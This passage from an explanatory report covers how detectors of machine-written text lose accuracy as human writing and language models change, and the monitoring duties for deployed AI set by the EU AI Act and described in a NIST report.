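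Ren and colleagues next trained detectors on data from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary supervised models estimated a rise in machine-written text more than three times as large as the adaptive model's estimate. Nobody has the true figure for 2025, but the experiment on older abstracts suggests that the ordinary models were misclassifying newer human writing as machine-written. A commercial detector, Pangram, gave an estimate close to the adaptive model's, so a supervised model with enough training data may avoid most of the error. But the adaptive model was worse at detecting machine-written text in this setting, so its own estimate could be too low.

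This kind of ageing could affect Barracuda's estimate of machine-written spam, although probably not by much. In the earlier calculation, a detector flagged 46% of emails, which implied a machine-written share of 45% at a false positive rate of 1%. If the false positive rate had risen to 5%, the share would be (46 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 43%. False positives matter far more when the true share is close to zero, as it was in 2020.

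New language models also cause drift. In Ren and colleagues' test, the detector Pangram was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models, but when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, it flagged only 34% of the new model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI. It improved greatly after an update in May, which shows how long an operator may have to wait for a supplier to retrain a model. Pangram's own test had found 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, so the detection rate depends on the kind of writing and the prompt.

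Adaptation needs a batch of new texts with something in common, and it can't separate groups that have become the same. Ren and colleagues express the limit as

highest possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies on human and machine text. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the TV between human and machine text fell to 0.2, no detector could exceed 60% balanced accuracy, however often it adapted.

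### Monitoring duties in law and official guidance

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. It does not prescribe a drift test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, its duties should in practice start on the same dates.

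The shop's classifier, mail filter and assistant would not normally count as high-risk. A similar classifier that sorted job applications could.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveys the difficulties of monitoring but sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It lists drift detection among the unsolved challenges and how often to monitor among the open questions. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, and the report gives no official threshold for a drift alarm or standard interval for retraining.
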